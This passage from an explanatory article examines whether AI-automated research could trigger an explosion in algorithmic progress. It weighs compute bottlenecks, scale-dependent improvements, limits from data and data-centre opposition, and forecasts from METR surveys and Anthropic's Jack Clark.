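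If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion in algorithms is that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips prevents an explosion unless β is negative. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, and even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

One statistical argument favours the pessimistic result. If total computing were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed completely. However, the pessimistic result depends on the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. A later Epoch AI estimate suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments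 as for its final training runs that year. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed, the number of experiments in their data is wrong.

Researchers can also learn from experiments on small models and apply the results to larger ones. If their ability to do this stays constant, it doesn't affect the estimates. But if AI systems became much better at it than people, the same chips would support more useful experiments, and the bottleneck would be less severe than past data suggest.

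### Improvements that depend on scale

Small experiments are of limited use if some algorithms work well only in large models. Hans Gundlach and co-authors reported in 2025 that algorithmic progress had in fact been faster at large scales, which is the source of the 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold estimates above. Cunningham and colleagues accept this finding and illustrate its importance with an extreme example. Let A be the quality of the algorithms, T the computing used for training and C the resulting capability:

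C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose that A and T are both 100, so that C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't change C, because there isn't enough computing to use the better algorithms. If the company then doubles T to 200, C rises to 40,000. In this case, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

The record may partly reflect what companies chose to work on. They expected to have more computing power every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that made better use of a fixed amount. An AI system with a limited supply of chips might concentrate on finding such algorithms, as some university researchers already do. Past progress can't show how well this would work.

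Besides chips, data and opposition to data centres could limit progress. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Filtering out poor training text brings a gain only once, but AI could help create new training material. Opposition to data centres matters as long as progress depends on more computing. Local resistance led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

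AI might also become better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. It learns most easily from tasks a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues show that this kind of ability is enough to sustain the feedback loop, which only requires that AI get better at AI research. Progress in algorithms could then accelerate while growth in AI's usefulness to the wider economy did not.

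### Forecasts

In August 2025 METR published a survey that asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, about the growth of effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. The experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8 percent.

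Little more than a year later, METR reported the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. If capability depends on effective compute as the ECI data suggest, that is already more than half of a threefold acceleration on a logarithmic scale. The figure covers only one company, but it makes the superforecasters' 8 percent estimate look low.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2026 that there was a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. METR makes no such prediction, but it did not find conclusive evidence of any major obstacle that would slow AI progress during the coming year.
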